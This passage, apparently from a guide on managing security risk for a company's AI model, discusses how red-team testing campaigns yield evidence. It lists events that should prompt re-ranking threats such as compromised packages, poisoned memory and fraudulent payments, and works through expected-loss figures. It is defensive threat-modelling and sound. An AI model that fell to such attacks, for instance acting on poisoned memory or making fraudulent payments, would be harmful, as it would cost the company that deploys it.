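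A test that separates safe agents from unsafe ones more sharply can provide far more evidence with fewer tries. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean tries of the kind above. For compromised packages, a few carefully built attacks on a copy of the company's systems would therefore provide more evidence than thousands of random ones.

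### Events that should trigger a new ranking

Some events change an estimate so clearly that the team shouldn't wait for the next back-test.

| Event | Estimate to change |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | Damage of a success; the team may also need a new row |
| Someone publishes a working attack | Attempts per year, and the chance of success once the team has tried the attack |
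| A component enters the KEV catalogue | Attempts per year |
| The company changes the model | Chance of success in every row that depends on the model, and the rate of destructive mistakes |
| The assistant starts reading material from a new source | Attempts per year |
| The company raises the spending limit | Damage of a fraudulent payment |
| The assistant gets more work | Tasks per year, for its own mistakes |
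| The company repairs a flaw or adds a defence | Chance of success, or damage |

A published attack should raise the estimated number of attempts only moderately. A KEV entry is stronger evidence, but it may come late or not at all. VulnCheck saw attackers use two newer Langflow flaws that were still missing from the KEV catalogue when Garrity wrote. If the company uses the affected software, it should install the fix before it re-ranks the threats. Garrity notes that a recent CISA directive recommends patching some flaws within three days.

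When the model changes, the team needs new tests as well as new estimates. It can start by replaying the attacks that worked on the old model, but the new model may resist all of them and still have weaknesses of its own. The team should also repeat the ordinary tasks, since the rate of mistakes may have changed.

After the first round of testing, a small change can alter the order. The original plan leaves about $15,600 of expected loss in each of the four tested classes and $10,000 in poisoned memory. If a new permission doubles the damage poisoned memory can do, that class's expected loss rises to $20,000 and it moves from last place to first. The team should therefore base each new ranking on the losses that remain after repairs, not on the original table.

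Attackers don't announce when they change targets, so the team also needs to rank the threats again on fixed dates, perhaps every three months. If nothing important has changed, this may take only an hour.
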